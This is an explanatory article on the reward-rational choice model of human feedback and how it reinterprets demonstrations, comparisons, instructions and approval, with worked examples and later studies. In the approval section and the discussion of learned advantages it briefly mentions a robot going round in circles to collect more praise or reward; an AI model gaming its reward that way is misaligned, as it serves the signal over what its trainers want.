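# How the reward-rational choice paper reinterprets earlier kinds of human feedback

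## The 2020 paper and its model of human choice

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their behaviour instead of following an objective written by an engineer. It estimates a reward function, which gives each possible course of behaviour a number for how good it is. People can provide evidence about this function in many ways, such as demonstrating a task, picking the better of two attempts, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the machine off. Reward-rational choice is a mathematical model that treats all of these acts as roughly rational choices from a set of options.

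The model comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Hong Jun Jeon of Stanford and Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley. Jeon and Milli contributed equally. The three posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2020, revised it in June and published the final version at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, at the end of the year.

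The reward-rational choice paper starts from the poor record of hand-written reward functions. An engineer who writes one for a robot arm has to trade efficient motion against keeping a distance from the table and from people nearby. A weight on efficiency that makes the arm move smoothly in one setting may bring it too close to a person in another. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, the dissertation that grew out of this work, uses the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to put numbers on distance to other cars, the speed limit and reaching the destination. Researchers had therefore turned to human behaviour for information, and by early 2020 they had a long list of usable signals, most with their own method. A robot that received both a demonstration and a push had no obvious common scale on which to combine them.

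### Options and what they stand for

In this literature, a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions over a fixed number of steps. The reward function, *r*, scores whole trajectories. Much human feedback, such as a sentence or a button press, is not a trajectory, so *r* cannot score it directly.

Jeon and colleagues interpret feedback using a choice set and a grounding. In their model, the person chooses from the options in the choice set, *C*. The set is explicit if the person sees the options, as when a robot shows two trajectories and asks which is better, and implicit if the robot has to assume them. For example, someone demonstrating a task isn't shown any options, so the robot assumes they chose from every trajectory they could have performed. The grounding, ψ, is a function that maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories, so that the robot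 can compute the option's reward. In a comparison, the options are already trajectories, so the grounding leaves them unchanged. For an off switch, the grounding maps pressing the switch to the trajectory in which the robot halts where it is, and leaving it alone to the trajectory the robot was about to complete.

With both in place, the probability that the person chooses option *c\** is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

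Here ξ is a trajectory, and 𝔼 marks the average reward over the trajectories to which the grounding maps an option. The numerator grows exponentially with the reward of the chosen option. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every option in the set, so the probabilities sum to one. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational, and the constant β (beta) is the rationality coefficient. The person chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best option when β is large. Jeon and colleagues also allow, in a footnote, options that stand for single actions, which the model scores by the reward that can still follow from them.

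Any type of feedback that fits this equation, for some choice set and some grounding, counts as a reward-rational choice. This definition is broad, and applying it consists almost entirely of choosing the set and the grounding, which the equation does not specify how to do.

Learning then runs the model backwards. If the grounding gives one trajectory per option, Bayes' rule yields the robot's new belief about the reward:

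$$P(r \mid c^*) = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))} \cdot P(r)$$

*P(r)* is the belief before the feedback, and *Z* rescales the result so that the beliefs over all candidate rewards sum to one. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarised the procedure similarly in March 2020. Once the options and what each implies for the agent's behaviour are specified, the Boltzmann assumption gives a likelihood that can be used in Bayes' rule. The exact calculation is often intractable, so practical systems approximate it or find only the single most likely reward function, commonly represented by a neural network's weights.

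As beta grows without limit the person never errs, and the equation shrinks to a set of constraints:

$$r(\psi(c^*)) \ge r(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for all } c \in C$$

The reward functions that satisfy these constraints are the feasible rewards. Jeon and colleagues use this form in their running example, a small grid with a rug between the start and the goal. A reward function there consists of three weights: one for staying off the rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. Each piece of feedback rules out some combinations of weights. The form is easy to draw and compute with, but a single mistake by the person can permanently rule out the true reward.

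### One update by hand

Suppose two paths lead to a goal. One crosses two rug cells and the other goes around the rug. The robot has two candidate reward functions. Reward A gives −1 per rug cell and reward B gives +1. Reaching the goal adds the same amount to both paths, so we can ignore it when comparing them. The detour then scores 0 under either reward, while the rug path scores −2 under A and +2 under B.

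The person takes the detour. With beta at 1, someone whose reward is A would take it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and someone whose reward is B with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If the robot initially considered A and B equally likely, its belief in A rises to 0.88. With beta at 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and belief in A rises only to 0.55. The constraint form rules out B, because B would require 0 to be at least 2, leaving only A.

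Each such choice multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^(2β), so ten independent detours at β = 0.1 provide as much evidence as one detour at β = 1. The equation uses only the product of β and the reward, so a careless person who minds the rug a great deal behaves the same as a careful person who minds it a little. The robot cannot tell the two apart from these choices alone and has to get β, or the scale of the reward, from another source.

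The same example shows the risk of an implicit choice set. If a locked door had blocked the rug path, the person would have taken the other path under either reward. The choice would have revealed nothing about the reward, so the robot's belief in A should stay at 0.5. A robot that wrongly assumes both paths were open would still raise its belief to 0.88. In their closing discussion, Jeon and colleagues call this a major concern for reward learning in general.

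### Why an exponential

Psychologists, economists and AI researchers had used Boltzmann choice for decades. Jeon and colleagues add a justification of their own, which starts from a person who satisfices, that is, who settles for good enough. Such a person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}[r(\psi(c))] = \max_{c \in C} r(\psi(c)) - \varepsilon$$

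Many patterns of choice meet this condition. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most unpredictable of them, because any other would assume regularities for which the robot has no evidence. Maximising entropy with the average reward held fixed makes the logarithm of each option's probability a linear function of its reward, and taking exponentials gives the Boltzmann form. The physicist Edwin Jaynes published this result in 1957. Beta is the one value that produces the required shortfall. It approaches infinity as the shortfall approaches zero, equals zero for someone who chooses at random, and is negative for anyone who does worse than random.

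For the two paths under reward A, the average shortfall is about 0.24 when beta is 1, about 0.90 when beta is 0.1, and exactly 1 when the choice is a coin flip.

This makes Boltzmann choice a cautious model of a person when the robot knows only an average about them. The derivation can't establish whether people actually choose this way, which is an empirical question. It also doesn't justify using the same beta in different situations, because beta depends on the options. If the worse path crossed twenty rug cells instead of two, a person with the same shortfall of 0.24 would have a beta of about 0.22.

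*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reinforces that point with a later derivation. It starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which taking in information before choosing has a cost. The best policy for a person facing this cost again has the exponential form, with beta equal to one over the cost of information, plus a term for whatever they tend to pick by default. Beta now measures how easy it is to see the relevant difference, so it varies from question to question. Xing treats the resulting model of comparisons as motivated by the theory, not strictly derived from it. In one three-item example, people compare B with C ten times as attentively as they compare A with C. Every majority vote favours the truly better item, but the standard fit with a single beta wrongly ranks B above A, because B's win over C looks much more decisive. More data would not fix this.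 Xing also reports a perceptual experiment in which the sensitivity of choices to real differences varied sixfold between people, a large variation to represent with a single beta.

### Reviews and revisions

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), two of the four referees doubted that the unification was useful. One compared the paper with the periodic table, whose layout exposed missing elements, and complained that the paper "does not reveal a new method". Another asked what anyone could now do or think that they could not before, and suspected that the separate methods had stayed separate because the common form is inefficient. A third admired the paper but wanted it to address the burden that giving feedback places on people. The fourth asked how well the choice equation fits real people, since the whole paper depends on it and the submission had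 no experimental section.

Jeon and colleagues ran experiments on what they call the meta-choice. If a person can either correct a robot or switch it off, then the kind of feedback they use is itself a choice from a set, and it carries information too. The experiments used a grid with a goal and some lava, and a simulated person who could give both kinds of feedback. In one layout every possible correction ran through the lava, so switching off was best; in the other, a correction was best. One learner used only the feedback it received. A second also considered the kind of feedback the person had passed over, and it ruled out more reward functions and had lower regret. Regret here means the true reward lost in new environments by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. The second learner's advantage grew as the simulated person became better at picking the right kind of feedback,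 and disappeared when the person picked at random. A learner that wrongly assumed the person had picked deliberately had high regret. Since the simulated people followed the paper's own equations, the experiment measures how much information the meta-choice would carry if the model were true of people, which nobody had tested.

It persuaded the sceptical referee who had mentioned the periodic table to recommend acceptance. The referee who had missed the costs lowered the score from 8 to 7 because of the others' doubts about novelty. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), the referees first wondered whether the paper was a literature review, but then agreed that its framing helps in comparing existing algorithms and that the meta-choice model is new and useful.

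Between the June 2020 version and the final one, the paper's emphasis shifted from the meta-choice, which had won the referees over, to the survey of prior work, which had worried them. In the June abstract, Jeon and colleagues promise two new sources of information, which they present in a section headed "Looking forward". The first is the meta-choice, accompanied by the lava experiment, and the second is a hypothetical type of feedback in which a person marks the best segment of a trajectory. In the final abstract, they use the formalism "to survey prior work through a unifying lens" and only discuss its potential as a recipe for new sources. They moved the formal treatment of the meta-choice and its experiment to an appendix.

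That framing is probably fairer. Milli concedes in the dissertation that older approaches, such as Bayesian inference from demonstrations, could in principle handle any kind of behaviour, given a model of how that behaviour depends on the reward. Reward-rational choice is a method for writing such models. This is a modest contribution, but useful to anyone who has to write several and wants them to be compatible.

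Jeon and colleagues believe that the recipe applies to many types of feedback, but they do not argue that it applies to all. One referee had asked for an example that does not fit, and Milli later supplied one, temptation, in which a person acts against what they would want on reflection. A learner that models this person as simply rational can never recover the preferences they held before the temptation. It can recover them by asking the person to choose between whole menus of options instead, because someone who foresees the temptation will pay attention to what is on each menu. A person who is deliberately teaching also breaks the assumption of reward-rational choice, since they choose what is most instructive rather than what scores best. In that case, however, Milli found that a robot does better if it still assumes plain reward-rational choice than if it assumes the person is teaching.

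Researchers still use the 2020 paper's vocabulary. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the framework as a mathematical theory for combining types of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) defines its human feedback by a choice set, a grounding and a beta, and scores demonstrations action by action, as a footnote in the 2020 paper permits. Progress in combining the types has been slower. *MAVRL* (2026) cites reward-rational choice as one way to give each type its own likelihood, but still describes learning from several types at once as difficult in practice.

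## Demonstrations and comparisons, from 2000

Demonstrations are the oldest form of feedback that Jeon and colleagues reinterpret. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) set out the problem of finding a reward function from observed good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator behaved optimally, so in every state the demonstrated action had to do at least as well as any other. Far too many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore favoured reward functions that made the demonstrated action much better than the next best.

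In *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich built the gap into the constraints. The demonstrated path must outscore every alternative, and the required gap is larger for alternatives that resemble it less. If no reward satisfies all the constraints, the method allows some violations but penalizes them. In the terms of the 2020 model, both methods use the constraint form, with violations penalized rather than forbidden.

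The next versions were probabilistic. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007) treats the demonstrator as noisy and computes a probability distribution over reward functions. Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) instead looked for the single reward function that best explains the demonstrations. They averaged the features of the demonstrated paths, such as how much motorway a driver uses, and chose the maximum-entropy distribution over paths that matches these averages. Under this distribution, a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

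In the 2020 recast, the choice set is Ξ, the set of all trajectories, and the grounding is the identity, meaning that each trajectory stands for itself:

$$P(\xi_d \mid r, \Xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_d))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}$$

Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method fits the reward-rational formulation closely but not exactly. Jeon and colleagues call it the exact match because it performs the full Bayesian update. However, it scores each action by the best future reward that action allows, which corresponds to the version over actions in the 2020 paper's footnote. Ziebart's method uses the likelihood over whole paths but keeps one reward function instead of a belief over reward functions.

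Although the reinterpretation leaves the algorithms here unchanged, it shows that a demonstration is a comparison between what the person did and everything they did not do. The robot's conclusion therefore depends on which alternatives it includes in that comparison.

### Comparisons

Someone who can't fly a helicopter may still be able to tell which of two flights was better. Christian Wirth and colleagues surveyed the methods that use such judgements in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017). Much of this work used the judgements to learn a policy, a rule for acting, without recovering a reward function. Most methods that did recover one used constraints.

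Two papers from 2017 used the probabilistic approach. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had a robot generate pairs of trajectories, chosen so that a person's answer would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-picked features with a neural network and asked people to compare clips lasting a second or two. Developers of large language models later adopted this method to tune their systems.

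The recast is the simplest in the 2020 paper. The choice set is the two trajectories shown, and the grounding is again the identity. For a given beta, the probability of preferring the first then depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(\xi_1 \mid r, \{\xi_1, \xi_2\}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)]}}$$

Christiano's own model departs from this slightly by assuming that people answer at random one time in ten.

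If the reward is linear, one answer removes half of the feasible rewards. Write the reward as *w* · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory, such as rug cells crossed, and *w* lists their weights. Preferring ξ₁ then means

$$w \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi_1) - \Phi(\xi_2)\right) \ge 0$$

If some *w* strictly satisfies the inequality, −*w* violates it. Multiplying all weights by a positive number changes no ranking, so we can restrict the candidates to a sphere centred on zero, and the first answer keeps exactly one hemisphere. Later answers divide a region that is no longer symmetric, so a badly chosen question may remove only a small part of it, or nothing. This is why Sadigh's robot selects which questions to ask.

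A demonstration imposes one such inequality for every alternative trajectory. In the rug grid of Jeon and colleagues, a comparison between a path over the rug and one around it rules out rewards that favour the rug, but it gives no information about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out rewards that penalise the goal, since some of the alternatives never reach it.

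### Chance, and too many trajectories

The reinterpretation of demonstrations assumes that people choose whole trajectories. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that people can't do this in a random environment. For example, when a person steers a robot along the edge of a rug, the robot may slip onto it, and under the whole-trajectory model it would interpret the slip as the person's choice.

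The 2020 paper's footnote on single actions already offers a remedy. Ghosal and colleagues use a close relative of it, multiplying the probabilities of the actions at each step:

$$P(\xi \mid r, \beta) = \prod_{(s_t, a_t) \in \xi} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s_t, a_t))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s_t, b))}$$

*Q* is the reward expected after taking an action in a given state. The footnote's *Q* assumes that the person will act perfectly from then on, whereas Ghosal's "soft" *Q* assumes that they will keep choosing noisily. The objection is right about the main text, but a small change fixes the problem, so that the slip no longer counts as evidence that the person likes rugs.

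A harder problem is that the sum over all trajectories in the demonstration formula is usually impossible to compute. Earlier researchers approximated it by sampling or by looking only near the demonstration. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, from August 2025, replaces the set of all trajectories with a ranking. Its algorithm, LEOPARD, ranks each demonstration above the trajectories the robot has produced so far, and models each item as a Boltzmann choice over itself and everything below it. LEOPARD can therefore also learn from two kinds of feedback that have no entry in the 2020 formalism: failed demonstrations, which it ranks below the robot's behaviour, and a person's ranking of several demonstrations.

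In tests with synthetic feedback, LEOPARD beat two existing ways of combining demonstrations with comparisons in four simulated environments, including a lunar lander and a four-legged walker. The method keeps the exponential choice rule but drops the assumption that the person chose from every possible option, which seems reasonable. However, its set of options consists of what the robot happens to have tried rather than what the person considered.

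### What people judge in a clip

Comparisons have an explicit choice set, so the main dispute is about how rewards determine which option people prefer. Since Christiano's paper, most researchers have assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions.

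Suppose every step costs 1 until the robot reaches a goal. One two-step clip shows it moving towards the goal and another shows it moving away. Both sum to −2, so the standard model predicts a coin flip, but most people would surely prefer the first. Knox's alternative scores a clip by its regret, here meaning how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. (This is a property of a clip, unlike the regret that measures how well a learned reward performs.) When actions have certain outcomes,

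$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where σ is the clip and *V\** is the most reward obtainable from a state onwards. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them.

Knox and colleagues also prove that when people compare outcomes by summed reward, the robot can fail to learn which action is best, however many answers it gets. For example, suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a gamble loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A person who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the robot never learns whether to gamble. Occasional mistakes would help, because their frequency shows how far apart the outcomes are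 in value. A person who judges decisions instead would rank the gamble above the safe action if the prize were 11 and below it if the prize were 9, whether the gamble won or lost, so the robot would learn whether to gamble.

The researchers then collected preferences from online workers in a grid-based delivery game. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour.

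The two models coincide when outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Jeon and colleagues define reward over complete trajectories of fixed length, after which no more reward can be earned. The objection therefore applies less to their 2020 reinterpretation than to the common practice of comparing short clips as though they were complete. For clips with a common start, one could change the grounding so that a clip stands for itself followed by the best possible continuation. But the best continuation depends on the reward the robot is learning, and the 2020 definition does not let a grounding depend on the reward.

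Summed reward has nevertheless worked well in practice. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that Dragan co-wrote, explains why. It shows that if people judge by regret, the standard method learns the optimal advantage, which is how much each action loses compared with the best one available. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. An estimate can go wrong if it gives the best action in some state a value other than zero, because the robot may then get more reward by going round in circles.

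Training can also change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to follow one model or the other and got answers close to the model they had taught, although in a follow-up experiment the training for one of the models did not carry over to a new task. They add that the models' differences largely disappear in most language-model training, where people judge a single response instead of a sequence of decisions. The question remains open in 2026. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless applies regret to language models.

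### When the robot assumes the wrong options

The weak point for demonstrations is the implicit choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping kept them from noticing the cheaper one. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and paying more.

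Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by how the set of options the robot assumes relates to the set the person had, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. This gives five classes, because when the robot's set lies entirely within the person's, every option in it was available to the person.

Each class had 24 trials in four 20×20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own set, and the robot inferred the reward twice, once with the correct set and once with the wrong one. Regret is the true reward lost by using the wrong set, so it is negative when the error happens to help.

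| Robot's assumed set | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than the person's | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger than the person's | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The worst class had a mean regret of 2.06, when reaching the goal was worth 2. The neighbouring class, in which the robot's set contains all of the person's, had a mean regret of 0.23. The median was zero in every class, so the high mean comes from a few runs with very high regret, the largest being 24.7.

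The disasters happen because the robot's set leaves out paths the person considered. Suppose the person can think of only two paths, both long and full of lava, and shows the slightly better one. If the robot's set contains that path and some shorter, safer ones, but not the other bad path, the person appears to have picked the worst option available. The robot concludes that the person prefers long paths through lava, which is the opposite of the truth. This can't happen if the robot's set includes every path in the person's, because the robot can then tell that the person avoided a worse one.

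Freedman and colleagues prove that the first two rows mirror each other exactly, because swapping the two sets turns any case in one class into a case in the other, with the opposite effect. If both errors are equally likely and the person would give the same demonstration either way, the expected regret is zero.

Random sets are not very realistic, so a fifth grid uses a plausible human bias. The person considers only paths that end at the goal, since "goal" suggests an ending. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and also considers a path that avoids the lava but ends elsewhere. The person's best path is long and touches lava. The robot assumes the person rejected the lava-free path, and the robot's regret is 0.67.

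Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large set of options. That guards against the worst class of error, but in their biased example the robot's set was already the larger one. Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey gave the opposite advice in 2021, arguing that a robot is safer if it underestimates what people can demonstrate. Neither rule looks dependable without evidence of which options people consider.

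### How much each one teaches

Jeon and colleagues used their model to let a robot decide which kind of feedback to request. The robot worked in eight 25×25 grids, four for learning and four for testing, with rewards that depended on the colour of each cell. At each of ten steps, it chose the question expected to leave the fewest feasible rewards. The robot learned a great deal from demonstrations at first and then almost nothing, while comparisons taught it more slowly but eventually taught it more. A robot that could request both asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later. It ended with lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and reached that level in fewer steps than one limited to comparisons.

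Other researchers had already chosen this order by hand, and Jeon and colleagues took the result as support for it. However, the simulated people never made mistakes. The selection rule also favored demonstrations, because it scored them by the average number of possible rewards they would leave and scored comparisons by the worst case.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people at different levels of rationality (beta) and measured how much a robot could learn about the reward from the best available question of each type. Demonstrations revealed the most when beta was high, but comparisons revealed more when it was low, even though beta was the same for both. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from an enormous set of trajectories, many of which reveal nothing about the reward. With a comparison, the robot can restrict the choice to two trajectories that differ in a useful way.

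Beta is also unlikely to be the same for demonstrations and comparisons, because showing a robot how to do a task is often harder than judging two attempts. Most earlier work set beta to 1 or used one fixed value throughout. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it separately for each type of feedback. They asked people to pursue a reward function the robot already knew, then found the beta that best explained what people did.

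Overestimating beta harms learning more than underestimating it. In the two-path example from the previous section, suppose someone who dislikes the rug has a beta of 0.1 and crosses it anyway, as they would 45% of the time. A robot with the right beta lowers its probability that they dislike the rug from 0.5 to 0.45, but a robot that assumes a beta of 1 lowers it to 0.12. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices for any positive beta the robot assumes, and assuming a low one only makes the robot learn more slowly.

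Fitting beta also helped with some demonstrators who weren't Boltzmann-rational, such as simulated ones who cared too little about the future. It did not help with demonstrators who overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Fitted betas improved learning from demonstrations, especially when the robot chose which type to request, but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was small, and the researchers had made the controls slip to make demonstrating hard. Still, it shows that asking for demonstrations first is a poor general rule, because the better type to request first depends on how well people can demonstrate the task.

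Ali Larian and colleagues returned to the error-free case in July 2026 with *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. In a small grid with two features, they measured what fraction of candidate rewards remains feasible after a given amount of feedback. With five randomly drawn queries of each type, demonstrations leave the smallest fraction. With unlimited data, the order reverses and comparisons leave the smallest fraction.

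In the proof of the reversal, every constraint from an optimal demonstration ranks a best path above some alternative, and a comparison could supply the same ranking. Comparisons can also rank two mediocre paths, which optimal demonstrations never do. The advantage of comparisons is strict only if at least one of these extra rankings does not already follow from the demonstrations, which Larian and colleagues assume. This assumption probably also explains why demonstrations stopped being useful in the 2020 experiment.

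Comparisons may need many queries to overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, and demonstrations stayed ahead throughout, with comparisons coming close only from about 15. Well-chosen comparisons would presumably catch up sooner than random ones. Like the two earlier studies, this one counts queries and ignores how long each takes, which favours demonstrations when giving one takes longer than judging a comparison.

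## Language, approval and physical corrections, from 2012

Demonstrations and comparisons already consist of trajectories, but a sentence, a scolding or a push on the arm does not, so much of what the robot learns from these depends on which trajectories the grounding assigns to them.

### Instructions

For language, the 2020 paper cites *A Joint Model of Language and Perception for Grounded Attribute Learning* by Matuszek, FitzGerald and colleagues (2012), a study of how a robot can learn to pick out the objects that a sentence describes. For example, if someone says "Here are the yellow ones" about a table of blocks, the robot should select the yellow blocks. The study involves no rewards or trajectories. Its system had a parser, which turned the sentence into a logical expression, and a set of visual classifiers, which judged whether each object was yellow, triangular and so on. The system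 learned both together from scenes in which someone had described some of the objects and indicated which ones they meant. For an unfamiliar word, it added new classifiers and gradually learned whether one of them matched.

This system also uses an exponential formula, but only to weigh different readings of a single sentence. It doesn't model why the speaker chose that sentence over another. Jeon and colleagues took the term "grounding" from this research, along with the problem of deciding what words refer to. They assume that the robot has solved that problem, and add a model of a speaker who tends to pick the instruction that leads to the best behaviour.

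The choice set, Λ, contains every instruction that makes sense in the setting. If *G*(λ) is the set of trajectories that obey instruction λ, the grounding treats all of them as equally likely:

$$P(\lambda^* \mid r, \Lambda) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \text{Unif}(G(\lambda^*))}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \text{Unif}(G(\lambda))}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

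Suppose a robot can go round the rug to the goal, cross the rug to the goal, or stay put. One person values these at 10, −4 and 0. Another wants the robot to stay put, and values them at 0, −4 and 10. Each can give three instructions, and beta is 1.

| Instruction | What it allows | Average reward, first person | Probability | Average reward, second person | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
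| "Avoid the rug" | Going round, staying put | 5 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.007 |
| "Go to the goal" | Going round, crossing | 3 | 0.12 | −2 | Below 0.001 |
| "Stay put" | Staying put | 0 | 0.006 | 10 | 0.993 |

The robot can work out which person is speaking by considering what each could have said instead. "Avoid the rug" has an average reward of 5 for both people, but the second person would almost certainly have said "stay put". A robot that began with even odds is now 99% sure that it is dealing with the first person, and should move. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning.

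The inference depends on which instructions are in the list. If there were a fourth, "go round the rug", which allows only that path, the first person would nearly always use it, and the probability of "avoid the rug" would fall to 0.007 for both people. The robot could then no longer tell them apart when it heard "avoid the rug". The choice set is implicit, as it is for demonstrations, and is probably harder to guess because people can make up new sentences.

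Jeon and colleagues state that their formulation is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning. The two do have the same structure. A speaker chooses among utterances by imagining a listener who takes them literally, and the real listener reasons backwards from the choice. But the speaker in the standard model tries to be informative. They have one meaning in mind and favour words from which a literal listener would be likely to guess it. If we leave out the effort of speaking, the probability of an utterance is

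$$P(\lambda \mid \xi) \propto \exp\left(\alpha \log P_{\text{literal}}(\xi \mid \lambda)\right)$$

where ξ is the intended trajectory and α plays the part of beta. For a speaker who means "going round", "avoid the rug" and "go to the goal" are equally good, because each gives a literal listener an even chance of guessing right. This speaker would use each half the time. The reward-rational speaker prefers "avoid the rug" by about seven to one, because the worst misunderstanding leaves the robot idle, while "go to the goal" might send it across the rug. The models therefore match only if expected reward replaces informativeness as the speaker's aim. That is a sensible change for someone instructing a robot, but it does change the predictions.

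One referee of the paper by Jeon and colleagues asked why the grounding should be uniform. An instruction such as "prefer to avoid water" ranks trajectories without ruling any out. The definition of a grounding allows any distribution, as the paper notes in passing, so this is an objection to the default rather than to the model. The default also makes the average reward depend on how many trajectories of each kind exist. If "avoid the rug" allows one direct path with a reward of 10 and 99 wandering paths with a reward of 0, the average is 0.1, and the model predicts that hardly anyone would say it. Real speakers presumably trust the listener to choose sensibly among the trajectories their words allow.

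In their rug illustration, Jeon and colleagues ground "avoid the rug" only in paths from the start to the goal. This excludes aimless trajectories, but it also excludes standing still, the example they use elsewhere to explain why pragmatic reasoning matters.

### Reward and punishment

Someone training a robot can also approve or disapprove of what it does. Earlier researchers had found that treating approval as a numerical reward for the robot to maximize can backfire. A robot that earns praise for each step towards a goal may learn to go round in circles to earn more praise.

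*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), the 2020 paper's source for this type of feedback, instead treated approval as a label saying that an action was right. Its algorithm, Advise, counts the "right" and "wrong" labels for each action in each state. For example, if labels are correct 80% of the time and an action starts with an even chance of being right, three more approvals than disapprovals raise that chance to 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.98. One of the paper's referees at NeurIPS objected that calculating with the counts turns the labels into values. The objection is fair, but the robot does not add these values up over time, so it has no reason to go in circles. Griffith and colleagues tested the method on the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the feedback came from a simulated trainer.

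If human feedback labels an action as right or wrong, it should not depend on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by having online workers train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal as quickly as possible without crossing some green cells. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. In the first two rounds, the dog either crossed the green cells (bad), took a detour (alright) or took the best path (good). In the third round, every dog took the detour.

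On average, people praised the first step of that last round if the dog had been bad before (feedback of 9.8) and punished it if the dog had been alright (−18.3) or good (−10.8).

Jeon and colleagues cite this result as their reason for departing from the literal reading. In their model, the choice set is {+1, −1}. Reward stands for the trajectory the robot carried out, ξ_R, and punishment for the trajectory the person expected:

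$$P(+1 \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R)) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{expected}}))}$$

Approval thus becomes a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected, which the robot may never see. If the robot stays put, the first person from the rug example approves with probability 0.98 if they expected it to cross the rug, but only about 0.00005 if they expected it to go round. A robot that hears praise learns only that staying put was better than whatever the person expected. If it wrongly assumes they expected it to go round, it concludes that staying put is better than going round, when it is actually worse. The model therefore needs a theory of what people expect, and the 2020 paper does not provide one.

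The dog experiment suggests that this theory can't be simple. If people expect a learner to repeat itself, the workers whose dog had been alright saw exactly what they expected, so the model predicts that they would reward and punish equally often. Their feedback was clearly negative. The good dog's trainers should have been the most disappointed, but their average feedback was slightly higher than that of the alright dog's trainers, although the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps people expect improvement, or compare the dog with the best path once they know that it can avoid the green cells.

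MacGlashan and colleagues have a similar difficulty with their own model, in which feedback measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

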